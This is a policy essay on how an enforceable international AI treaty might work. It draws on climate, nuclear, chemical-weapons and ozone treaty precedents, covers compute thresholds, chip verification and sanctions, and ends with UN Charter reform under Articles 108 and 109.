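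Under the Kyoto Protocol's penalty, a country that exceeded its target by 100 million tonnes was supposed to emit 130 million tonnes less in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving the protocol or refusing a new target. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period.

All 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period to the end complied, although nine did so only by using credits from abroad. That count excludes the United States and Canada. Several eastern European countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed after communism. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

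The Paris negotiators gave up binding targets largely to bring in the United States, whose Senate would have rejected them, and big developing countries such as China and India. Shortly before the final vote, the American delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in the provision on rich countries' targets. The agreement's compliance committee must be "non-punitive", which is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend.

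The Paris Agreement has clearly done better on participation, but its effect on emissions is less certain. When governments adopted it, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme put the figure at about 2.8°C under existing policies. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the drop, and nobody knows how much the agreement sped up their spread. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets, and they face almost no consequences for doing so.

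Comparing the two agreements doesn't isolate the effect of binding force, because they also covered different countries and dates. Alkan Olsson's *What Role for Soft Law in Building and Developing the Climate Change Regime?* argues that the effects of hard and soft law on climate rules depend mainly on political salience, the perceived state of scientific knowledge, and the bargaining power of the states that favour each form. Similar factors would affect an AI agreement, particularly if the most powerful states preferred soft law or disputed the danger.

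### What carries over to AI

*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where states want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Agreeing on a common format for AI incident reports is a fairly benign problem. Agreeing on a strict limit on training is a much more malign one because the leading AI states are rivals.

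The case for accepting weaker promises in exchange for wider participation also depends on whether partial compliance reduces the harm proportionately. If nine equal polluters each cut their emissions by half and a tenth does nothing, total emissions fall by 45%. But if nine states prevent their developers from building a dangerous model and a tenth does not, everyone may still face the danger. The nine may have gained time, or made the project more expensive by withholding chips, but they do not get nine tenths of the protection. The "acceptable" level of compliance could therefore be much higher for AI than for most pollution.

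An agreement on AI has one advantage over an agreement on climate change because only a few states currently host the leading AI developers. The finding that small groups negotiate more effective treaties is encouraging for an agreement that starts with those states, though they are also the hardest to punish.

The comparisons suggest that real consequences for a breach matter more than whether the wording is binding. Kyoto suggests that those consequences must also apply to a party that leaves. Governments submit new targets every five years under the Paris Agreement, but a similar schedule may be too slow for AI, because developers could release several generations of frontier models between one set of pledges and the next.

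## What an enforceable AI treaty would have to contain

Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by withdrawing, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties. Governments could write a much tougher treaty on AI without changing the UN Charter, because states can agree to almost any limits, inspections or majority voting. The Charter restricts them in two ways. Under Article 103, its obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, so states cannot authorise one another to use force that the Charter forbids. They also cannot oblige the Security Council to act.

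One of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Scher and colleagues want to stop companies from building AI far beyond human ability because they fear it could kill everyone. Their draft is stricter than the example treaty because it bans the largest training runs even under inspection.

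The boldest article in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets any party sabotage, seize or bomb computing equipment as a last resort, even in countries that have not joined. They base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. The rest of the draft does not depend on such a contested reading.

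### A limit that inspectors can measure

A numerical limit prevents disputes only if both sides can measure the limited quantity and get the same result. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion only roughly, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, which many seismologists attributed to differences in geology. The two governments ratified the treaty in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure explosions, including at the test sites.

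Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

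The draft's limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. A low limit is safer if models become dangerous early, but it is harder to check. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about 12 days but need more than three years to reach 10^26. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to find much smaller clusters.

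The limit would also have to change as developers learned to do more with less computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for making such revisions binding. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical is slower because each state must ratify the amendment.

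Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could therefore block a permanent reduction.

### What inspectors can verify

The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are the closest precedent for inspection. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check it against records with the help of cameras and seals. Before the 1991 Gulf War, this system failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, although some of the work took place at a complex that inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol giving inspectors wider access, but states can decline to join it.

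An AI inspectorate would likewise have to find hidden facilities as well as check declared ones. Chip inventories are a good start because so few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, such as a cluster of 1,000.

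Checking declared data centres poses a different problem. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a banned computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one. Inspectors could count the chips and read the operator's logs, but the operator could have falsified the logs. Switching off the chips would assure inspectors that no training is under way, but it would also stop every useful service running on them.

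Researchers are working on less drastic methods. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training from power, network and chip data with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip, including recordings in which the researchers hid training inside work declared as serving customers. This is a realistic form of cheating, but a data centre may contain tens of thousands of chips.

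*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of verification that could each catch violations independently. The layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services) need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Violators could probably evade the layers that rely on devices in or around the chips until researchers make substantial progress. The table grades the main methods, drawing mostly on Baker's team and on Ansari, who based his ratings on published research, not new tests.

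| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventories** | Who owns the chips and where new ones go | Trade data usable now; a full registry needs engineering work |
| **Satellites and power data** | Where large data centres are and how hard they are running | Usable now, but cannot reliably identify training |
| **On-site inspection** | Whether declared chips are present or switched off | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
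| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Whether staff know of a secret project | Usable now; effectiveness unclear |
| **Location checks by signal delay** | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term; a basic system might cost under $1 million to set up and maintain |
| **Network taps and outside sensors** | Whether a cluster did the work its owner declared | Needs research; some versions could be fitted to existing chips |
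| **Meters or off-switches inside chips** | How much computing took place, with a means of stopping it | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread widely |

Even the more advanced designs for outside devices are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic for both sides to check, but it gives only a schematic design. For now, inspectors could probably enforce a high limit on data centres of 10,000 chips or more, if the host states let them in and accepted frequent shutdowns when the evidence was unclear. They could not reliably enforce a limit of 10^24 operations against a determined government.

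### What would escape inspection

More efficient training methods would gradually undermine any fixed limit on training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, which a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete in about two weeks.

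Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore want states to restrict research as well as computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking compliance by having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned project exists, or by letting inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Such checks would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and researchers can write down new ideas without a data centre.

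Developers could also spread training over many sites. Ansari describes start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one project whose sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. A developer could also divide a run among cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could present a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate runs of 10^22. The treaty would have to count all training that contributes to one model, including later additions, and require cloud companies to share their records.

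A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company could therefore keep a finished model to itself and use it to design more efficient successors without starting another large run. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small installations in different places may together rival a large one while each stays too small to detect. No one could confirm that a model's owner had deleted every copy, either, since leading open models take up only about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Inspection is therefore much more likely to work before and during a training run than after it.

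### Who decides that a state has broken the treaty

If inspectors find evidence of a breach, a body the accused state cannot control must judge that evidence. A clause accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice would help resolve disputes over the treaty's meaning, but a judgment could take years.

The IAEA's Board of Governors is a better model. None of its 35 members has a veto, and it can report a state to the Security Council by majority vote. It reported Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. In 2011 it reported Syria, by 17 votes to 6, over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed action against Syria, and the Security Council took none. The board can find that a state has broken its obligations, but any permanent member of the Council can veto a penalty.

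The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rule on starting an inspection. Any party may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, but it must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

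No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that publicly accuses another may reveal its intelligence sources, provoke a similar demand in return or, if the inspectors find nothing, help a cheat look innocent. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a set number of routine short-notice inspections each year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

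Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse its voting rule. Their Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Council also decides by consensus whether a state has broken the agreement, even when the accused state is a Council member.

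They argue that neither power would join on other terms, and that each would keep watching the other with its own satellites and spies. They may well be right, but between the two main powers their draft then works like the old arms control treaties, in which each side judged the other's compliance and decided for itself how to respond. State B could get a ruling against a great power only if the treaty denied the accused a vote and let inspections go ahead unless a large majority of the other members objected.

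### Penalties that the accused cannot block

The Security Council has found a way to stop a veto from blocking sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions on Iran. Any state in the deal could report that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto of that resolution would bring the sanctions back.

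Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China could not prevent this, but they declared it legally void and refused to take part. Snapback also failed to restore inspectors' access, which Iran had cut after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. At that point Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

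The Security Council could use snapback for AI without amending the Charter. It could adopt sanctions in advance that would take effect when the treaty's technical body reported a breach, unless the Council voted to suspend them. Legally, this might work even against a permanent member, since its veto could not block the sanctions. But all five permanent members would first have to let such a resolution pass, and they have accepted snapback only for Iran.

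A group of states can enforce a treaty without the Council by agreeing to withhold trade. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The parties could also suspend the trading rights of a member that broke the rules, but they usually preferred to help it comply. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadlines, the parties restricted its exports, and international funds later paid to close its factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals.

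The Montreal Protocol's trade rules could not deter undetected breaches. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned worldwide since 2010, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists detected these emissions, which official reports had not revealed, by measuring the atmosphere. A secret AI training run would release no such chemical for foreign scientists to measure.

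### Who controls the chips

An AI coalition could deny a violator new chips, the machines that make them, and cloud services. A small number of companies control the supply, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that frontier AI chips need. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. American companies design most of the chips and run the largest cloud services. American export rules cover many foreign products that use American technology.

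Suppose State A is a small, rich country that has filled its data centres with imported chips. The coalition could refuse it replacements, end technical support and close its companies' cloud accounts abroad. State A could finish its current training run on the chips it had, but it would struggle to train the next generation of models. These measures would therefore work better as a threat made in advance than as a way to stop a run in progress.

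If State A were China, the threat would be weaker. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so the coalition would have less to withhold. China also has its own chip industry, although its factories lag behind TSMC's. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the target's own innovation. China can also retaliate. When it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, manufacturers abroad soon ran short, and the restrictions became central to its trade talks with the United States.

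The United States would be harder still to punish. Most of the supply chain is in its own territory or in countries that rely on it for defence. In theory, the Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's machines in Arizona and Taiwan could stop shipping chips to California, but Taiwan would endanger the military support it depends on. The United States would also have to administer many of the controls, so a coalition could hardly use them against it. Its main reason to comply would be that China might otherwise stop restraining itself.

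States could make the penalties more equal by preparing them before any breach. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences, off-switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and placing important data centres in third countries. Their draft requires none of these. The necessary hardware is years away, and a government that accepted it would give rivals power over part of its economy and have to trust that nobody could hack the off-switch.

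### Joining and leaving

Negotiators often delay a treaty's entry into force until all the essential states have joined. This protects the first members from being bound before the others, but it gives each essential state a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required 44 named states to ratify it, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. An AI treaty could start with the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, and later bring in others through trade rules and help with costs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund for poorer countries in 1990, and China and India joined soon after.

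North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed the weakness of an easy exit. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declarations. They demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and a month later North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only a day of notice remained. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, and those sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

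Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. The rule is sensible, but a government planning to break the limit would have no reason to cooperate. The treaty could instead attach the condition to the goods when they are exported. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to demand their material back if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip suppliers could write a similar right into their export licences. They would still have to recover the chips, but a refusal to return them would automatically end further supplies.

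The treaty should also provide that penalties for an earlier breach survive withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, a state remains responsible for what it did while it was a party. A clause fixing the length of a chip embargo would make it harder for a state to escape penalties by withdrawing, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol.

### A duty to legislate at home

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people on its territory and to its own citizens abroad, and to back them with criminal penalties. Six years after the convention took effect, most parties still lacked complete legislation to do this. The American statute that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no state that right.

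An AI treaty could require each state to pass its implementing statute before receiving any benefits of membership, such as licence-free chip imports. The statute would need to let a court stop a training run within hours, make executives criminally liable and give inspectors a right of entry. It should also protect employees who report violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports and obliges other member states to offer these employees asylum. The treaty's technical body would have to review each statute, since an exception like the American one could defeat the inspection clause.

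### A framework convention or a treaty among a few states

Governments could start with a framework convention like the one Singapore's foreign minister mentioned in September 2026. Almost every state could join and agree on definitions before later protocols set a limit. States without frontier developers would have a say from the start, which might reduce their suspicion that rich countries want to keep the technology to themselves. Their membership would also help if they later hosted large data centres.

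Adopting a framework convention first and a binding protocol later has had uneven results. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years after the ozone convention, helped by new evidence of damage over Antarctica and by the small number of companies that made the chemicals. The first binding emission targets, set by the Kyoto Protocol, did not apply until 16 years after governments adopted the 1992 climate convention. Advanced AI also has few producers, but the leading governments have much more to lose from limiting it than they did from limiting ozone-depleting chemicals. If an AI protocol took as long as Kyoto's targets to apply, more efficient training methods might make chip inspections useless before they began.

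The alternative is a detailed treaty among the few states that can train frontier models. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They then opened it to all states, and more than 100 joined. The negotiators moved quickly partly because they built on earlier talks and left out underground tests, since they could not agree on how to check compliance with a ban on those. But France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

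An AI treaty with few members would have the same problem with outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. These are rough guesses, and stolen model weights could shorten both periods. On these estimates, the founders would have to use the time to bring in other countries and offer them access to computing in return.

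The small treaty is the better way to limit training, because its success depends on a few governments and the inspections are so demanding. A wide framework convention would suit incident reporting and domestic safety laws, and states could negotiate both at once. Export controls would support either agreement, and members could keep a shared list of countries barred from buying chips. But as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, it seems hard to stop a member from later abandoning the list.

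The founders would therefore need every major supplier, not just the states with frontier developers. That includes Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which China would not accept as an ordinary party. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement that involves the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

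## What a review of the UN Charter could change

A small AI treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and its founders would need trade measures to influence the rest. The UN Charter already binds nearly every state, and it lets the Security Council impose new duties on all of them without their further consent. But any permanent member of the Council can veto such a decision. Some governments now want a conference to review the Charter, which could in principle change the veto.

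### What the Security Council can already impose

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, sets the UN's budget and decides how much each member must pay. On most matters outside the organisation's own affairs it can only recommend. The Security Council has much stronger powers under Chapter VII of the Charter. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and Article 25 obliges every member to carry out its decisions. A decision takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, with no permanent member voting against. (Abstaining does not count as a veto.)

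Most Chapter VII decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but in April 2004 the Council used that power to make general law. Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard related materials and control their export. Earlier that year, Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. A new treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify, while the resolution applied at once, even to states that had no say in its wording.

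The vote was unanimous, but several governments, including India and Pakistan, questioned whether 15 states should legislate for everyone else. Nearly all states have since reported to the committee that the Council set up, but many still lack some of the required laws. The committee has no inspectors and cannot penalise anyone.

The Council could probably do the same for AI. The Charter does not define a threat to peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council could require every state to license large training runs and punish anyone who conducts one without a license. State A would then have to pass the kind of statute the example treaty depends on, even if it had never joined the treaty.

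Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If an AI resolution copied that definition, State A could exempt its developer by authorising the training run.

The larger obstacle is that any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution. The United States and China host most of the leading developers and would probably block limits on their own companies. They might accept a resolution aimed at terrorists and criminals, since the American government has suggested that its dialogue with China could cover the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to such groups. Resolution 1540 similarly passed without restricting the permanent members' own arsenals. An AI resolution is therefore most likely to pass if it does not restrict the most capable developers.

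### How members can amend the Charter

Members can amend the Charter in two ways. The General Assembly can adopt individual amendments under Article 108, or a General Conference of all members can review the whole text under Article 109. *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026) reproduces Article 109 in full.

| | Article 108 | Article 109 |
|---|---|---|
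| **Starting the process** | A member proposes an amendment in the General Assembly | 129 Assembly members and any nine Security Council members call a conference |
| **Adopting a change** | 129 Assembly members | Two thirds of the conference, with one vote per state |
| **Bringing it into force** | 129 ratifications, including all five permanent members | The same |

The Assembly needs 129 votes to call a conference, which is two thirds of its 193 members, rounded up. In most Assembly votes, only members that vote for or against a proposal count towards the total, so if 160 did so, 107 votes would be enough. Decisions under Articles 108 and 109 require two thirds of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 65 members do any of the three, the Assembly cannot call a conference.

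No permanent member can veto the Security Council's vote on calling a review conference, so nine of the ten elected members could supply the votes needed even if all five permanent members were opposed.

The permanent members regain their veto when a Charter amendment goes to ratification. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, so they could also stop an amendment that the other 192 UN members had ratified.

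Once in force, an amendment binds every member, including up to 64 that have not ratified it. This is a rare exception to the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. An amendment could therefore bind State A against its will, unless State A was a permanent member. State A might respond by leaving the UN. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the delegates who drafted it agreed that a member could leave if it was unable to accept an amendment.

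### Why no review conference has met

Many smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and Article 109 was part of the compromise that won them over. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, an opinion article by Justin Haner, claims that they signed on condition that a review conference would meet within ten years. According to Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros told a symposium that 17 states accepted the Charter only because of this promise.

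Article 109 required only that, if no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, the question of calling one go on that session's agenda. The conference would be held only if a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council voted for it.

In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should be held "at an appropriate time". The Council agreed the next month despite a Soviet vote against (Ryan, 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). Bellion-Jourdan reads "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of saying that governments had not agreed to go ahead. The Assembly wanted "auspicious international circumstances" and appointed a committee to suggest a date. Year after year, governments concluded that the time was not right, and the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

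The Assembly voted in 1967 to keep the committee in existence, and the committee's chairman said that any member could ask the Secretary-General to reconvene it. Bellion-Jourdan sees this and a new Assembly resolution as possible routes to a conference. Some supporters want the International Court of Justice to confirm that the committee can resume its work, but he warns that the judges could take a long time and might rule that it can't.

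Members have had more success with Article 108, but only in changing the size of UN bodies and the voting rules that depend on that size. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All five permanent members nevertheless ratified the changes, which took effect in August 1965. Ryan suggests that decolonisation had changed the permanent members' calculations by bringing so many new members into the UN.

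*How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* (Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman, 2024) counts three amendments to the Charter. One, in force since 1968, adjusted Article 109's voting rule to fit the enlarged Security Council. Another, in force since 1973, doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members. No amendment has limited the veto.

### The Article 109 Coalition

Campaigners for a review conference officially launched the Article 109 Coalition in New York in September 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025). They had been organising as the UN Charter Reform Coalition since May 2024. The Swedish foundation helps fund the coalition, and Democracy Without Borders reports that the Minderoo Foundation's founder, Andrew Forrest, announced a $1 million grant for its secretariat and diplomatic work. The Club de Madrid, a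 forum of more than 100 former heads of state and government, is a member, and in June 2026 it called for a conference that would, among other things, give global institutions more regulatory power, according to the coalition's news page, Article 109 (2026).

But former leaders have no vote in the General Assembly, and few governments have clearly backed a conference. Brazil, India and South Africa did so jointly in November 2024. Haner adds Kazakhstan and The Gambia, which he says endorsed Article 109 in September 2025, and Romania, which called for invoking it in 2026. That makes six of the 129 governments the coalition needs. Haner also counts 148 countries that asked for UN reform at the September 2025 meeting, but a government can want reform without wanting to reopen the Charter.

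Two more governments moved in this direction in September 2026, though neither went as far as the coalition would like. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that members should review the Charter, but she does not mention a conference in the words Ryan quotes. Haner had written that Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, promised to submit amendments that month. Anews' *Kyrgyz president calls for UN decisions to be treated as binding* (2026) reports that Japarov's speech instead proposed a public register of how states carry out UN decisions, with a series of responses when a state persistently fails to do so. He asked the permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using their vetoes in such cases.

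Even the best-supported change to the Security Council does not yet have the declared support of 129 states. According to a UN transcript, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want permanent seats, said that more than 110 states had explicitly backed adding both permanent and elected members. Ryan notes that talks on reforming the Council have continued since 2009 without agreement on a package.

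The coalition's timetable is slow for a problem like AI. *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, a Global Governance Forum page that once hosted the campaign's news, gives target dates of 2027 for a General Assembly resolution and 2030 for the conference. If the conference opened in January 2030 and took a year to agree on amendments, and ratification took about 20 months, as it did in the 1960s, the amendments would take effect around September 2032.

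### A court that every state must accept

The coalition lists uncontrolled AI among the dangers that justify a review, but it has no blueprint for amending the Charter. The most developed blueprint is *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), from the Global Governance Forum, which Lopez-Claros directs. The forum later published supplementary proposals in *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, also with the Global Challenges Foundation's support.

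State B's first difficulty is finding a court that can hear its case. The Second Charter would make the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice compulsory, so State A could no longer avoid a judgment by withholding consent. Members would have to amend the court's statute too, but that follows the same procedure as amending the Charter.

State B would still need a rule for the judges to apply. If State A had joined the example treaty, the treaty could already have given the court jurisdiction, and State B would gain little from the amendment. If State A had not joined, the judges could hear the case but could not hold State A to the treaty's computing limit. State B would have to rely on general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad. Compulsory jurisdiction is therefore most useful when combined with a way to make rules for states that refuse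 to join treaties.

### Limits on the veto

Even if State B won its case, a permanent member could veto enforcement of the judgment. The Global Governance Forum proposes letting the General Assembly and a new Parliamentary Assembly together override a veto in certain cases. Citizens would elect the new assembly's members directly, or national parliaments would choose them. The Forum does not propose abolishing the veto, because it expects the most powerful states to leave if members tried.

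The Parliamentary Assembly is meant partly to address a fair complaint about the General Assembly. Because every state has one vote, the 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority while representing fewer than a tenth of the world's people. Large countries would not readily let such a majority overrule them. A Parliamentary Assembly could give large countries more weight, though many of its members would come from countries without free elections.

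The forum is counting on permanent members to accept an occasional defeat to avoid isolation. If State A, as a permanent member, vetoed sanctions over its developer's training run and the two assemblies overrode the veto, every UN member would have a legal duty to apply the sanctions. The override would remove State A's legal protection but not its economic or military power, and a chip embargo would still depend on the few countries that supply the chips.

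### Law-making for existential threats

Under the Second Charter, the two assemblies could also make binding law in an emergency. The Global Governance Forum describes this power as very limited, subject to strict conditions and meant for threats to human survival. Fiker Institute reports that Andrew Strauss, a legal scholar who worked on the proposals, described a review of such measures by the International Court of Justice.

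This power comes closest to supplying what the example treaty lacks, because the assemblies could make the treaty's computing limit law for all 193 UN members. A developer could then no longer escape the limit by moving to a country outside the treaty. The assemblies would first have to agree that very large training runs threaten human survival, a claim that scientists dispute, and the judges might then have to review that finding. A rule against AI systems that help criminals break into banks would probably fall outside the power.

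The forum chose not to write a separate protocol on AI. It argues that technology changes so fast that any protocol would soon be out of date, and that AI affects every field of the UN's work. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a number such as 10^24 operations into the Charter. It is a weaker reason for having no AI institution, because members could create a body with the power to revise a limit, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can for some chemicals.

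### Acting on companies

The Charter places duties on states, so a UN decision normally affects a developer only through a national government. But the Security Council already reaches people and companies in two ways, neither of which required amending the Charter.

The first is the sanctions list. Since 1999 the Council has obliged all states to freeze the assets of people and organisations it names for links to the Taliban or Al-Qaeda. It could name an AI developer in the same way. A company with customers and bank accounts abroad would be harmed immediately, while one that worked only for State A's army might be barely affected.

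The Council also set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. A similar tribunal could try executives who start forbidden training runs, if states arrested them.

These powers need better safeguards than the Council first gave them. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freezing of assets belonging to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the sanctions list, because he had had no proper chance to answer the accusations. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. An AI developer could afford much longer litigation, and European courts might refuse to carry out sanctions that the developer could not challenge.

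The published proposals are less ambitious on companies than on the veto or the court. The forum's plans include a standing UN peace force, but it would be poorly suited to auditing data centres. The UN would need some of the powers of a federal government to license, inspect and fine developers itself.

### Whether the permanent members would ratify

The main reason to doubt that a conference would succeed is that any of the five permanent members can veto ratification. Jorge Castañeda, a former foreign minister of Mexico, said in 2023 that he could not imagine them approving a loss of their power (*TRT World's Calls for amending UNSC’s veto power grow amid Gaza carnage*).

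The coalition replies that if most of the world had agreed on a new text after years of negotiation, the few states blocking it would face greater political consequences. It also cites research by Mahmoud Sharei, who found that permanent members had three times ratified amendments they first opposed or did not support in the Assembly. But all three amendments enlarged UN bodies without taking away anyone's veto. The coalition's other example is the landmine treaty, which succeeded even though not all five permanent members backed it, but armies could manage without landmines.

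Recent conduct does not suggest that the United States or China is about to change its mind. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from a number of international organisations. China speaks much more warmly of the UN, which Bellion-Jourdan treats as a hopeful sign. But one aim of the Council debate that China organised in May 2026 was to protect the outcome of the Second World War, which included China's permanent seat.

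*Reinventing the United Nations* (Daley, 2026) suggests that states could get around the ratification rule by writing a new charter. In 1787 the American states had to agree unanimously to amend their Articles of Confederation. Their delegates instead wrote a new constitution, which took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. The founders of the UN likewise replaced the League of Nations without using its amendment procedure.

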